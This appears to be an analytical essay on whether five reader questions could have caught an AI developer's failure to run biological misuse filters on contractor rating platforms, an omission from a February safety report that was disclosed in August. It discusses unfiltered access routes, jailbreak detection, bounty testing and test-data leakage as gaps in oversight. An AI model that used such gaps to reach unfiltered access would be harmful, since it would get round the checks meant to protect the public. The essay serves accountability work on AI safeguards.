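When Anthropic published its February report, its biological filters weren't running on its contractor platforms, and the public didn't find out until August. Would asking any of the five questions have revealed the problem sooner?

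The substitution test wouldn't have revealed that a much larger group of exempt users had gone unmentioned, because hardly any of the passage on exemptions, bounties and test prompts would be true of another developer. If anything, so much detail about small exempt groups probably made such an omission seem less likely.

The falsification question comes closer to finding the problem. Anthropic had stated how it would judge periods with the filters down, so a reader who heard about the contractors would have known at once that a central claim had failed. But the passage gave readers no way to learn about the contractors.

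Comparing the report with its predecessor wouldn't have helped much either, because the filters had been off since the beginning. In both documents, Anthropic said in almost identical words that it allows "some users" to access models without the filters. It meant customers it had vetted, but the sentence was also true of the contractors. The one relevant difference is that in 2025 Anthropic listed among its safeguards a more powerful set of classifiers that searched for jailbreaks after they happened, and by February it had given these less priority. A reader could have inferred that misuse was now less likely to be detected, but not where to look for it.

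Revising a document doesn't guarantee that anyone has rechecked its scope. Samadi lists the February report as updated on 26 May, after Anthropic had fixed the contractor platforms and before it told the public about them.

The evidence question would have been more useful if the reader had asked it about the whole deployment. The bounty hunters attacked a special version of the model, and the automated tests covered only three customer platforms. The investigators looked for jailbreaks and stolen keys, but a contractor needed neither. All of this evidence would have looked the same whether the filters were on or off for contractors, so it supported only a claim about the tested routes. Anthropic reasoned similarly about its dark-web searches, admitting that the investigators might have found no jailbreaks only because they hadn't got into the right places.

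Asking about routes would have been the most direct approach. A reader who knew that AI companies pay contractors to rate answers could have listed the routes, compared the list with the report and found the contractors missing. The conclusion was another clue, because Anthropic claimed a strong case that individuals and small teams wouldn't become much more dangerous through "product surfaces" or stolen weights, and an internal rating platform isn't obviously a product. A reader could also have asked to see the inventory of models "across different surfaces" that the company said it takes periodically but didn't print.

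Redactions would have made the answer less certain for a reader in February. Anthropic had removed one section on safeguards and one of the eight ways an attacker might get help. The removed text didn't cover the contractors, because Anthropic hadn't thought of those platforms as a source of risk, but a reader might reasonably have assumed that it did.

Two of the five questions could have led an outsider to ask about the contractors, but only someone with access could have confirmed that the filters were off, for instance by sending a forbidden question through a contractor's account. METR's review didn't cover this part of the report.

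A published inventory might have helped more than any question asked afterwards. Suppose Anthropic had been required to publish a row for each route, showing the number of users, whether the filters and logging were on, and when somebody last tested them. To fill in the test date for contractors, an employee would have had to run a test, and it would have failed. But the inventory only works if someone remembers to include the contractors' row.

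### The trouble with hindsight

The question about routes is easy to praise now that everyone knows the failure was a missing route. Anthropic's August report disclosed other problems that even a perfect list of access routes wouldn't have caught, such as the leak of test material into the training data. Asking whether the test scores would have looked different if the model had already seen the questions might have helped with that leak.

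A reader also can't tell from one known failure how often a question raises a false alarm. None of the five passages in the table, as published or quoted, accounts for contractors, so a question about routes would flag them all, whether or not the filters were working. Suppose 5 of 100 such passages conceal an unfiltered route. If the question flags those 5 and 60 of the others, only 5 of the 65 flagged passages have a real gap, or about 8%, which is barely higher than the 5% among all 100.

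A false alarm does little harm here, though, because nobody needs to stop a release over a summary that omits the contractors. The developer can settle the matter by stating that the filters run on those platforms and when it last checked. If it won't, readers learn something from the refusal that wasn't in the original passage.

Other companies' failures would make a better test of the questions, but there are few to use. The Next Web points out that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. That could mean that their filters ran everywhere, that nobody checked, or that somebody checked and didn't publish the findings. A fairer trial would give older passages, some with faults discovered later and some that held up, to readers who didn't know which were which.
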